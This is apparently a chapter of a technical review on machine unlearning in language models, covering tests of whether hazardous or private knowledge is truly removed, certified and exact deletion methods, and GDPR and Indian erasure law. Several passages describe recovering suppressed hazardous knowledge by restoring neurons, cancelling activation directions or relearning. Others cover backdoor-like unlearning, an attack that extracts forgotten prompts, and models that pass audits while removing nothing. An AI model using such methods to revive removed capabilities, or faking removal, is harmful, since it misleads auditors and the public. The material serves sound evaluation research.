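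Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, applied this test to publicly available models that had undergone unlearning in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. According to a press report, Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), they examined 23 models on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions of WMDP. Accuracy on the standard test had dropped towards the level of guessing, while general performance held up. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probability each model gave to the text of each possible answer, without asking it to choose a letter. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

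The two results are compatible, because an unlearned model may fail to connect the right answer with its letter and still assign the highest probability to that answer's wording. The correct answer would sometimes rank first without any knowledge of the subject, since a well-written correct answer can sound more plausible than the alternatives. But chance alone would put it first about a quarter of the time, well short of most of the time. The other nine models are harder to judge because their correct answers ranked first less often, and either removal or deeper suppression would produce that result. Infobae notes that the study did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack.

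### Signals inside the network

An evaluator with access to the weights can look for the answer in the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes before producing an output. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict the answer from the activations at one layer. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. The evaluator can also change some activations and check whether the model gives the answer again.

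Shone and Dunlap worked with individual neurons, each of which adds a fixed list of numbers to the signal passing through the network, scaled by how strongly the neuron is activated. They describe two ways unlearning lowered the scores.

The methods that scored best on the standard test acted like a backdoor, a behaviour switched on by a particular trigger in the input, in this case text about cybersecurity. Infobae reports that after unlearning, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on such text but stayed weak on other text. These neurons' output added noise that disrupted the computation of the answer.

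With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, a method meant to resist later training, the model seemed instead to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account, says that neurons active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times stronger, and hundreds of times stronger under TAR. This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that these methods did wider damage, affecting ordinary text as well as text about cybersecurity.

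Changing the activations gave more direct evidence. In some of the unlearned models, returning only a few dozen neurons to their earlier state put suppressed answers back in first place, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. For scale, one of the tested models has about 460,000 neurons. With K-FADE and CUT, two of the unlearning methods, cancelling a single direction in the activations raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Restoring old neurons does put back some of the original model, but one direction or a few dozen neurons could hardly contain the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, so most of that information must have remained in the rest of the network.

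Other internal measures show where the weights matter differently after unlearning. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, estimate how sensitive a model's loss on a set of texts $C$ is to each weight $\theta_i$:

$$\hat F_i(C;\theta)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x;\theta)$ is the loss on text $x$ and $|C|$ is the number of texts. Because of the square, increases and decreases in loss count equally. Ataee and Triantafillou calculate how much these sensitivities shift during unlearning, separately for the forget texts, for permitted texts from the same field and for general texts. Ideally the sensitivities would shift much more for the forget texts than for the other two groups.

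Ataee and Triantafillou ran 12 methods on four models and found that methods with similar forgetting scores could change a model's internals very differently. On Llama-3.1-8B with the WMDP texts, RMU shifted the sensitivities by 7.05% for the forget texts, 6.04% for permitted texts from the same field and 0.24% for general texts. The uncertainty on the second figure is more than a percentage point either way, so RMU may not have distinguished hazardous from permitted material. Adaptive RMU shifted the permitted texts slightly more than the forget texts, and three other methods barely changed any of the sensitivities. The researchers stress that a large shift is evidence of a change in the model's structure but does not prove that knowledge has gone.

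Similarly, a probe that finds nothing shows only that this probe could not read the answer from those activations. Deeb and Roger note that probes get low accuracy on RMU models even though jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge.

### Relearning

Early relearning tests trained the unlearned model on the forgotten facts themselves and counted the training steps until it could reproduce them. This count means little without the same count for a model that never learned those facts, because any model can learn a fact by training on it.

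Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by splitting the facts. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights of the original model and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The information is gone only if

$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been the other year, the unlearned weights should not be predictably different.

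Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it in four steps:

1. Collect facts that do not help anyone guess one another, and divide them at random into two groups.
2. Unlearn both groups.
3. Train the unlearned model on the first group.
4. Test it on the second group, which the new training never mentioned.

If accuracy on the second group returns, the training has probably undone a general suppression of both groups, since it can't have taught the model the second group of facts if the facts are independent.

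The experiments used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, academic questions from MMLU, WMDP questions with overlapping items removed, and the birth years of invented people. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. In most runs, the model trained on 628 facts and answered questions about 157 others. Unlearning used ordinary prose, while relearning and the final test used multiple-choice questions, so success could not depend on one format.

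Deeb and Roger calculated a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after relearning by the original model's accuracy after the same training. When they limited the loss of accuracy on retained tasks to 5%, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Relearning still restored much of the accuracy on the forgotten years when they increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retained tasks had fallen to 25%. This suggests that the retain term was not what prevented removal.

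A model that passes this test has resisted only one kind of training, with one set of facts and a limited number of steps. Some methods may only slow relearning. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, a model treated with the paper's own method needed 820 steps to return to 90% of its original performance on the target, compared with 290 for NPO plus a retain term. An evaluator who stopped after 500 steps would have seen only the NPO model reach that level, though both eventually did. A badly damaged model might also pass because it can no longer learn much, so the evaluator has to check that it can still learn unrelated facts.

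### Calculating how much came back

Deeb and Roger's recovery rate is a plain ratio and does not subtract correct guesses. If an original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a model with no knowledge left would score 25% and have a recovery rate of 36%. A measure that counts only accuracy above guessing is easier to interpret:

$$R=\frac{A_{\text{relearned}}-g}{A_{\text{original}}-g}$$

$A_{\text{relearned}}$ is accuracy on the held-out facts after relearning, $A_{\text{original}}$ is the original model's accuracy on them, and $g$ is the accuracy expected from guessing.

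Take an invented example in which the original model scores 60%, the unlearned model 30%, and the same model 55% after relearning. Guessing gives 25%. Before relearning, only $(30-25)/(60-25)=14\%$ of the measured knowledge was visible. Afterwards, the figure is

$$R=\frac{55-25}{60-25}=\frac{30}{35}\approx 86\%$$

So 86% of the measured knowledge came back. A plain ratio would give 55/60, or 92%.

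The calculation assumes that relearning teaches nothing useful for the test. To check this, the evaluator can give the same training to a model that never learned any of the facts. If that model then scores 35%, perhaps because it has become better at multiple-choice questions, using 35% in place of the guessing rate lowers the result to $(55-35)/(60-35)=80\%$. For full consistency, the evaluator should also give the original model this training, as Deeb and Roger did in their experiment.

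The small number of questions also limits precision. With 157 held-out questions, an accuracy of 55% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Even if the other figures were exact, the 86% recovery rate could lie between about 63% and slightly over 100%. Such a result would be strong evidence that much of the knowledge had survived, but it would be too imprecise to rank two methods with recovery rates of 80% and 90%.

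### When the test itself misleads

In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues question how reliable such results are. They argue that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model, reteaching it the knowledge they appear to recover. Results also vary from task to task, and many evaluations depend on accidental correlations. These faults could make unlearning look better or worse than it is. They propose that tests add as little information as possible and take account of the model's intended task.

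If a test trains a model on a forgotten fact and then asks for that fact, a correct answer doesn't show that the knowledge was only hidden, because the training could have taught it again. This objection is weaker when the test trains on some forgotten facts and asks about other, independent ones, but independence is hard to ensure outside artificial data. Deeb and Roger left out many of the original WMDP questions because several relied on the same information or tested a skill. If the training facts explain how a family of viruses behaves, they could help the model answer other questions about that family, and an evaluator would mistake new learning for recovery.

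Training on an unrelated subject almost removes this worry. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a project report from a BlueDot Impact course, describes such a test on six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been unlearned on WMDP biology with different methods. The new training used school mathematics problems, which can't have taught the model biology. The RMU version rose from 28.1% to 69.5% on the biology questions, close to the original model's 73.2%, while its MMLU score fell slightly. By the formula above, about 92% of the measured knowledge came back. A version treated with another method, IDK-AP, rose only from 35.2% to 40.4%. This small rise does not establish that IDK-AP removed more knowledge, because another test might have recovered the rest.

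The same project shows how a rise in the score can mislead. After the mathematics training, a model unlearned with gradient ascent and a retain term gained 27.7 percentage points on biology, but also 29.8 on MMLU. Unlearning had evidently broken the model, and the training repaired some of its general ability. Some biology knowledge must have survived, but the gain doesn't show how much, because better general reasoning also helps with multiple-choice questions.

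Feng and colleagues' concern about tasks is clearer when models' explanations are examined along with their answers. In a separate test, the project cancelled a direction in the activations of two unlearned models and examined a small sample of answers that changed to correct ones. Only 40% to 47% came with reasoning that supported them. In the rest, the reasoning was contradictory, made little sense or didn't support the chosen option. Much of this incoherence was present before the intervention, since even answers that were correct both before and after it had sound reasoning only about 60% of the time. One correct answer is enough to leak a private phone number, regardless of the reasoning given, but choosing the right option is much weaker evidence that a model could help with a complicated laboratory procedure.

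### Comparison with a model that never learned the facts

Feng and colleagues' objections leave open which tests to trust. Researchers can check a test by running it on models whose contents they already know. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built such models from GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, both tiny by current standards, using the birth cities of invented people as the facts. One model learned all the facts, and another never learned those in the forget set. A third learned them all and then went through unlearning with its lower layers frozen, so that the facts were still encoded there.

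Kaleem compared the results using AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen person gets a higher score from the tested model than a randomly chosen person gets from the never-taught one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the test does not distinguish the models, and 0 or 1 means it separates them completely.

Direct and reworded questions gave values between 0.51 and 0.58 for the models with hidden facts. Anyone relying on the answers would have concluded that these models had forgotten the facts. Probes, the logit lens and relearning did much better, with values between 0.65 and 1.00.

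These better tests gave conflicting results on real unlearning methods. After RMU on Qwen3, a probe identified the right city 10% of the time, the same as for the never-taught model. After NPO, the figure was 11% to 17%. By this measure, both methods had almost completely removed the facts. But when Kaleem trained the models on half of the forgotten people, accuracy on the other half rose much more than expected for a model that had never learned them. It rose even faster after RMU than in the model that still had all its facts. A probe that detects one form of hidden knowledge can therefore miss another.

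Only the probability of the true answer distinguished every unlearned model from a model that was never taught the facts. A model that never learned where someone was born has no basis for ranking the true city below others, but the unlearned models gave that city far less probability than the never-taught model did. Kaleem measured the difference in nats (natural-logarithm units). With RMU on Qwen3, the true city was 8 nats below the never-taught level, or about 3,000 times less likely. With NPO, it was 23 to 46 nats below. General damage explains part of this drop, because NPO also lowered the probability of cities by 10 to 17 nats for people no model had learned about. For people in the forget set, the probability fell a further 13 to 32 nats.

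The experiment is limited because each person had one fact, each answer was a single token, and the models learned the facts through extra training shortly before unlearning. Deeb and Roger preferred facts from a model's original training because facts added later may respond differently to unlearning. Some methods also failed to make the model forget enough without damaging it, so Kaleem could not compare them fairly.

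Making an answer less likely than it would be in a model that never learned it creates another risk, because the model's refusals could reveal what was removed. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attack that first identifies the forgotten subject and then reconstructs the questions used in unlearning. The attack recovered between 86% and 95% of those questions on three benchmarks. It also produced a fair number of questions that had not been used in unlearning, because the models refused these as well.

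Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, define the goal of unlearning as a return to the never-learned level, which they call restoration. They taught invented facts to small models from five open model families, then compared 820 unlearned versions with models retrained without those facts. In a controlled comparison at equal levels of forgetting, methods that aimed for restoration came about twice as close to the retrained models as gradient ascent and NPO did. Gradient ascent and NPO pushed the loss on forgotten facts far above that of the retrained models.

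They also found the opposite error, too little suppression. Some versions matched the retrained model on the wordings used in training and looked adequate by the common criterion. But on new paraphrases, their loss on the forgotten facts was on average 2.82 nats lower than the never-learned level. A lower loss means a higher probability, so these models still had some of the knowledge. Kaleem mistakenly cites this figure as another case of excessive suppression. In both studies, the target is a particular level of probability, and a model can end up above or below it.

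Yang and Yeung also designed a check that needs no retrained model. They measure how far the model's loss on each forgotten fact has moved from its value before the model learned anything about the forget set, and compare this with the change for similar facts that the model never saw. An unlearned model fails if its losses on the forgotten facts are clearly lower than on the comparison facts. In a test on a separate set of models with known contents, the model that still had the facts failed in all 45 cases, and the retrained model passed in 44.

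The check needs enough comparison facts to work at all. With $m$ forgotten facts and $n$ comparison facts, the smallest p-value that this statistical test can produce is

$$p_{\min}=\frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}$$

With four unlearned facts and four comparison facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. Yang and Yeung were testing up to 20 unlearned models at once and needed a p-value of at most 0.0025 to reject the first, so no model could have failed the check, however much it retained. With 16 comparison facts, the minimum falls to 1/4,845, and the check rejected 498 of the 820 models. Adding comparison facts takes little extra work because the model only has to be tested on them.

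Passing is still weak evidence that a model has been restored to the never-learned state. Only 28% of the models that passed were statistically equivalent to that state within the variation that Yang and Yeung saw between retraining runs. They also built models that only subtracted a fixed amount from the scores of forbidden answers, and these passed every output-based test in 12 of 45 cases. A developer would therefore have a fair chance of passing such an audit without removing anything.

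### Minimum evidence for each claim

One well-controlled recovery is enough to show that knowledge survived, but no finite set of tests can prove that the weights contain none of it. An evaluator who claims the knowledge is gone therefore has to report which tests failed to find it and how much effort went into them. For open-weight models, that effort should include further training that someone outside the company could afford. The same standard applies to data filtering, which *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards.

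| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users don't get the information | Direct and reworded questions, with several answers to each, in every language the service supports. |
| Determined chat users don't get it either | Also conversations over several turns, helpful context and jailbreaks, chosen by someone who did not develop the method. |
| The model behaves as if it had never learned the facts | Probabilities on new wordings, compared with a retrained model or with enough similar facts that the model never saw. A result too far below that level fails, as does one too far above it. |
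| The information is hidden in the weights | Recovery of facts that the test did not supply, well above the result for a never-taught model under the same conditions. |
| Tests found no sign of the information in the weights | Probability and internal tests, and relearning with split facts. The original and a never-taught model go through the same training, and the unlearned model can still learn unrelated facts. |
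| A dangerous capability is gone | All the tests in the row above, and tasks that require the model to use the knowledge. A multiple-choice score is not enough. |
| The model kept its other knowledge | General exams, and new questions about closely related subjects that the original model could answer. |

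## Deleting training records with a guarantee

Tests on a finished model can't prove that a training record has left no trace, but a developer can prove it from how the model was made. A record that wasn't used to compute the weights can't have influenced them. Deleting listed training records is therefore the only unlearning objective that allows a proof, either that the unlearning is exact or that the model matches one trained without those records to within a stated margin.

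### Sharded training

To avoid retraining from scratch for every request, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed limiting in advance how much of the model each record can affect. In ordinary training, every update starts from weights that all the earlier updates have shaped, so a record's influence spreads to everything that comes after it. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), contains that influence in four steps:

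1. Divide the training data at random into shards, with each record in exactly one shard.
2. Divide each shard into slices. Train a separate model on each shard, first on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on. Save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, before adding each new slice.
3. To answer a query, run all the models and combine their predictions by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities.
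4. When a deletion request arrives, find the record's shard and slice. Return to the checkpoint saved just before that slice, and retrain that one model from there without the record.

Suppose there are 20 shards of 50 slices each, and the record is in slice 30 of shard 7. The other 19 models never processed it, so they don't change. The operator restores model 7 from the checkpoint that covers slices 1 to 29 and repeats the rest of its training without the record. The operator also has to delete the old checkpoints from slice 30 onwards, because the record influenced them.

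The guarantee holds only if the models don't exchange updates during training and the rule that combines their predictions doesn't depend on the training data. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training a small extra model to weight each shard's prediction, but a deletion request might then require retraining that model too, and the gain in accuracy was modest.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that SISA's exact guarantee holds only if deletion requests don't depend on the models the operator has released. If people decide to withdraw after seeing what a model does, their choices may be related to how the data were split, and the remaining data are no longer split at random. The paper shows that guarantees are possible for such requests too if the shards are drawn independently of one another.

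### What the deletions cost

With $S$ shards and $k$ requests for randomly chosen records, the expected number of shards to retrain is

$$S\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^k\right)$$

The probability that one request leaves a given shard unaffected is $1-1/S$, and the probability that all $k$ requests do is $(1-1/S)^k$. With 20 shards, 10 requests affect about 8 shards on average, 60 requests affect about 19, and 100 requests affect nearly all 20. These figures assume that the operator handles the requests together. Handling 100 requests one at a time would mean retraining one shard per request, which takes as much computation as training the whole system five times. In experiments by Bourtoule and colleagues, the advantage over full retraining disappeared once there were more than about three times as many requests as shards.

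They considered this range wide enough in practice, because Google's experience with the right to be forgotten suggested about one request per million records. But the formula depends on the number of requests, not their share of the data. At that rate, a dataset of a billion records would attract 1,000 requests. Processing them in one batch would affect all 20 shards, so a large operator would need many more shards to save any computation.

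Slicing reduces retraining less than sharding does. On average, the operator still has to repeat about two-thirds of the affected shard's training for a single deletion request, because the later stages use more data and take longer. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the operator also has to store up to 1,000 checkpoints.

More shards mean less data for each model, and the loss of accuracy depends on the task. With 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA handled 8 requests on shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 requests on images of house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, SISA handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster, and the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. Each model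 was trained on only about 64 photographs per class.

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by starting from a network already trained on public images. Accuracy on a smaller image dataset was then about four percentage points lower with ten shards than without sharding. But the guarantee covers only the data used after that initial training.

An operator who knows which people are likely to request deletion can group their records in a few small shards. In a simulation with three countries whose residents requested deletion at different rates, this reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that people may withdraw their data because a model is biased against them, and that grouping their data could make its predictions less fair.

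### Guarantees that allow a small difference

Approximate unlearning with a guarantee permits a measured difference from the retrained model. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define it, in slightly different notation, as

$$P\big[U(A(D),D,D_f)\in T\big]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big[A(D\setminus D_f)\in T\big]+\delta$$

and require the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. $D$ is the training data, $D_f$ is the forget set, and $D\setminus D_f$ is the data without the forget set. $A$ is the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and $U$ is the unlearning procedure. $T$ is any set of possible models, such as all those that would reject a certain loan application, and $P$ is the probability that the procedure produces a model in that set. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two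 probabilities, and $\delta$ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. Setting both to zero gives exact unlearning.

If $\varepsilon=0.1$, the probabilities can differ by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}\approx 1.11$. So if 10% of retrained models would reject the application, between about 9% and 11% of unlearned models must reject it, give or take $\delta$. If $\varepsilon=1$, the factor is about 2.72 and the permitted range is roughly 4% to 27%.

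The same numbers limit what an attacker can learn. Suppose an attacker thinks a record is equally likely to have been deleted from the model or never in it. Ignoring $\delta$, examining the weights can raise the attacker's confidence in either answer from 50% to at most 52.5% when $\varepsilon=0.1$, or 73% when $\varepsilon=1$. A "certified" deletion can therefore give strong or weak protection, and readers can't judge which without knowing $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

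Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, allow the comparison model to come from any procedure that never has access to the forget set. In their method, the comparison model is a retrained model that has gone through the same unlearning steps. This definition protects the deleted records but does not require the unlearned model to be accurate. A procedure that replaced every weight with a random number would pass with $\varepsilon=0$, so the developer has to measure accuracy separately.

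### Certified removal from simple models

Weights very close to those of the retrained model can still reveal that a deleted record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which one weight is exactly zero unless a certain record was in the training data. If unlearning leaves that weight even slightly different from zero, anyone who inspects it can tell that the record was there. Their method, certified removal, therefore first reduces the record's influence and then hides what remains with random noise.

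It applies to linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. With the loss functions that Guo and colleagues use, such a model has a single best set of weights $w^*$, at which the effects of all the records on the loss balance. Deleting a record upsets this balance, and one Newton step, a standard method from calculus, approximately restores it:

$$w^-=w^*+H^{-1}\Delta$$

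Here $w^-$ is the new set of weights, and $\Delta$ is the deleted record's contribution to the gradient, which shows how strongly the record was holding the weights in place. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss on the remaining data curves around $w^*$. In least-squares regression, the step gives exactly the weights that retraining without the record would give. In logistic regression, a common method of classification, the step leaves a small error, and Guo and colleagues prove an upper limit on that error.

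The remaining error could still reveal something about the deleted record. To hide this error, the developer adds a random term to the loss when first training the model. Each deletion adds more error, and once the total reaches a fixed limit, the developer has to retrain the model.

Guo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a million images of indoor and outdoor scenes. Preparing them for deletions lowered their accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%, but they could handle more than 10,000 deletions at $\varepsilon=1$ before they needed retraining. A deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. The classifiers used features computed by a deep network that had learned from a billion Instagram images, and the guarantee did not cover those images.

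Some records are harder to remove than others because they have more influence on the model's weights. In a model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, oddly shaped digits had much more influence than typical ones. Removal is also harder when a model has many weights relative to the amount of data. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) found that, for such models, removal with a single Newton step requires so much noise that it damages what the model should keep, while two steps require much less noise.

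### Why deep networks are harder

A deep network's loss has many low points, training can end near any of them, and a single record may have helped to determine which one. A Newton step uses only information about the loss around the current weights, so it can't show where training would have ended without the record. The Hessian is also far too large to compute in full, with about $5\times10^{19}$ entries for a model with 7 billion weights.

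Researchers have extended certified removal to deep networks by approximating the Hessian, but Ren and colleagues still describe the shape of the loss as a key barrier. Koloskova and colleagues write that earlier guarantees require a smooth loss, which rules out many common networks, and that some of those guarantees need quantities nobody can calculate for a realistic model.

Their own method makes no such assumptions about the loss. It first shrinks the original weights, if necessary, so that their overall length is at most $C_0$. It then trains on the retain set for $T$ steps, limiting the length of each gradient to $C_1$ and adding random noise to every weight at each step. The limits control how far apart the unlearned model and the comparison model can be, and the noise gradually makes them hard to tell apart. In the simplest version, the variance of the noise is

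$$\sigma^2=\frac{9\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 T}\,(C_0+C_1\gamma T)^2$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the typical size of the noise. Because the noise affects every weight, its total length also grows with the square root of the number of weights. With the same limits, a model with a billion weights receives about 32 times as much noise in total as a model with a million. Koloskova and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier ones in practice, but this growth helps to explain why a guarantee that is valid for any network may still be hard to use on a large language model.

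### Differential privacy

A developer can also limit the influence of every record before anyone asks for a deletion. Differential privacy requires the inequality above to hold between training on the full dataset and training with any one record left out. If the original model meets this condition, it already counts as approximately unlearned for any single record, so the developer can leave the weights alone. Developers usually train such a network by limiting how much each record can change the weights in one step and adding noise.

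The noise reduces accuracy because it protects every record, including the great majority that nobody will ask to delete. Guo and colleagues trained networks to read house numbers and required them to support ten deletions. At $\varepsilon$ of about 0.1, a fully private network got 22.7% of the digits right. Accuracy rose to 71.2% when they made only the lower layers private and used certified removal for the final layer. These were small image networks, so the figures are a poor guide to how much accuracy a modern language model would lose.

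The protection also weakens as the number of records grows. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ for one record, it is 1 for ten records and 10 for a hundred. At $\varepsilon=10$, the permitted ratio is about 22,000. A person who appears in a hundred training documents may therefore have almost no protection, even though each document is well protected individually.

Researchers disagree about whether training with differential privacy counts as unlearning. Guo and colleagues regard it as sufficient for certified removal, since a record the model never memorised does not need to be removed from it. Bourtoule and colleagues reject it because the record keeps some influence unless $\varepsilon$ is zero, and with $\varepsilon=0$ the model could not learn anything. Each view is right for its own objective, which is approximate unlearning for Guo and colleagues and exact unlearning for Bourtoule and colleagues.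 Xu and colleagues add that differential privacy does not carry out a later deletion request. Even if the weights need no change, the operator still has to delete the record from the dataset, or the next model will learn from it.

### Exact unlearning for language models

Applying SISA directly to a large language model would mean training, say, 20 models, each on a twentieth of the text, and running all of them for every answer. Researchers have recently sought exact guarantees instead for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an already trained model to particular data.

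*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) adapts SISA by updating only a small number of weights. It trains one layer on the first slice of a shard, the next layer on the first two slices, and so on, while holding the other layers fixed. A record in a late slice therefore affects only a few layers. The method also trains several copies with the slices in different orders. It assumes that people will ask to delete only fine-tuning data, and its guarantee doesn't cover the original model's training data.

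In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a language model separately on each person's or document's data, record how the weights changed, and add all the changes to the original model, so that only one model has to be run. To delete one person's data, they repeat that person's fine-tuning to reproduce the change, then subtract it. With 500 people, this takes one short training run, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would have to start again with the other 499. If all 500 withdrew one after another, the method would need about 250 times less training in total than starting again each time.

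The subtraction is exact only if the second run reproduces the first, with the same random choices, software and hardware. The operator must also keep each person's data until that person asks for it to be deleted.

The main drawback is lower quality, since the separate changes interfere with one another. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, simply adding 200 sets of changes produced a model that gave the correct answers an average probability of 9%. Kuo and colleagues' full method, SIFT-Masks, raised this to 94%. Before any training, the method randomly chooses for each weight whether fine-tuning may increase or decrease it. It then stores a mask for each person, which lists the weights that changed for them, and applies only those changes when serving that person. Some earlier methods calculated their masks from the combined model, so one deletion could alter everyone's mask and require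 repeating all the fine-tuning.

The results varied on other data. On a set of medical papers, the score rose from 37.4 with simple addition to 80.7 with masks, but on mathematics problems it rose only from 18.8 to 22.6. On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, SIFT-Masks was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on everyone's data together. The masks for 500 people take up about 16 times as much storage as the model. The masks work only for people whose data are still included, and performance drops for anyone who has withdrawn.

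Kuo and colleagues merged up to 2,500 sets of changes, but their main experiments used models with only 700 million to 1.5 billion weights. Their guarantee also doesn't cover the original model's training. Earlier work kept data in separate expert modules, an approach related to removable modules for hazardous topics, but they think this would take too many resources for hundreds or thousands of people. They also say it isn't clear how to extend existing proofs of approximate guarantees to fine-tuning all of a language model's weights.

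### What the guarantee leaves out

To verify a guaranteed deletion, an outsider has to examine the procedure rather than the weights, because different datasets can produce the same weights. Bourtoule and colleagues assume that the operator is honest and suggest that a regulator could inspect the code. An auditor would also need evidence that the operator ran that code on the right data and replaced every copy of the old model. The operator can't replace copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

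Even an honest operator can delete only the records on the list. Bogen and colleagues avoid the term "exact unlearning" because readers might think it can perfectly remove anything. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attribute spread across many records. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system for screening job applicants that has to unlearn gender or race from thousands of applications. Deleting all those applications could make the model much worse, and researchers have developed separate methods for removing such features.

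The same limit applies to facts about a person. If Susan asks a company to delete a message containing her phone number, the company can retrain the affected shard and prove that the message no longer influences the model. But if the number also appears on her employer's website and in a neighbour's post, and both remain in the training data, the model may still give it to anyone who asks. The guarantee still holds, because a model retrained without her message could also reveal the number.

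The company could search for every copy and add each one to the forget set, but the amount of retraining would grow quickly with the number of copies. Ten copies scattered at random would affect about 8 of 20 shards, and sixty would affect nearly all of them, so one person's request could take almost as much computation as full retraining. A search for exact matches would also miss paraphrases, and some of the documents it found would belong to other people who may not want them deleted.

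## Removing private facts about a person from a language model

Suppose Susan now asks the company to remove her phone number, not just her message. The company has to work out what she is entitled to, find every place that holds the number, decide what to change in each, test the result and record what it did.

### What Susan can demand

Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides how personal data are used is called the controller. Article 17, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016), requires the controller to erase the data "without undue delay" if, for example, the controller no longer needs the data, Susan has withdrawn her consent, or the controller processed the data unlawfully. The controller normally has one month to reply to an erasure request.

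Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains the limits of the right in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. The exceptions include freedom of expression, legal obligations and public health, none of which is likely to justify keeping a private phone number. The controller must also take reasonable steps, given the cost and available technology, to tell other controllers that Susan wants their links and copies erased.

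The right clearly covers a copy of her number in a training file, a document index or a chat log. Lawyers disagree about whether it also covers the model's weights. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so in September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the EU's national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), because personal information may remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it.

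The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data was used to train it: that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model, and that someone obtains it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the time and money those means require. They may therefore expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use.

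*Development and deployment of AI models in a GDPR compliant way* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) sets out the opposing view that language models store no personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority had taken this position in July 2024. On this view, Susan can make demands about the chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not about its weights. The argument is plausible for a model that has learned only what phone numbers look like, but much weaker for one that reliably produces Susan's number, since the EDPB points out that information can relate to a person even in a form that only software can read.

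It is also unsettled whether unlearning would satisfy Article 17. The EDPB mentions techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", but only as safeguards beyond what the law requires. If a controller has processed data unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase part or all of the dataset, or even the model, as long as the order is proportionate. The regulator may consider whether retraining would fix the problem. Bogen and colleagues think that deleting a whole model because of one person's request would probably be too broad a reading of Article 17.

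### The Delhi judgment

On 29 May 2026, the Delhi High Court held in *Laksh Vir Singh Yadav v. Union of India* that the right to be forgotten is part of India's constitutional right to privacy. The case was about old court records that appeared in searches for people's names. Many of the petitioners had been acquitted or had settled their disputes. The court ordered de-indexing for 35 of the 39 petitioners, according to the Hindustan Times' *Indian Kanoon moves HC against de-indexing order*.

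De-indexing stops a search for the name from finding the record, which remains available by case number, court or date. The court also allowed masking, which replaces names in the public version with placeholders. It did not order anyone to delete the records, as King Stubb & Kasiva's *Right To Be Forgotten In India* (2026) stresses, so in the terms used for AI models, it ordered suppression.

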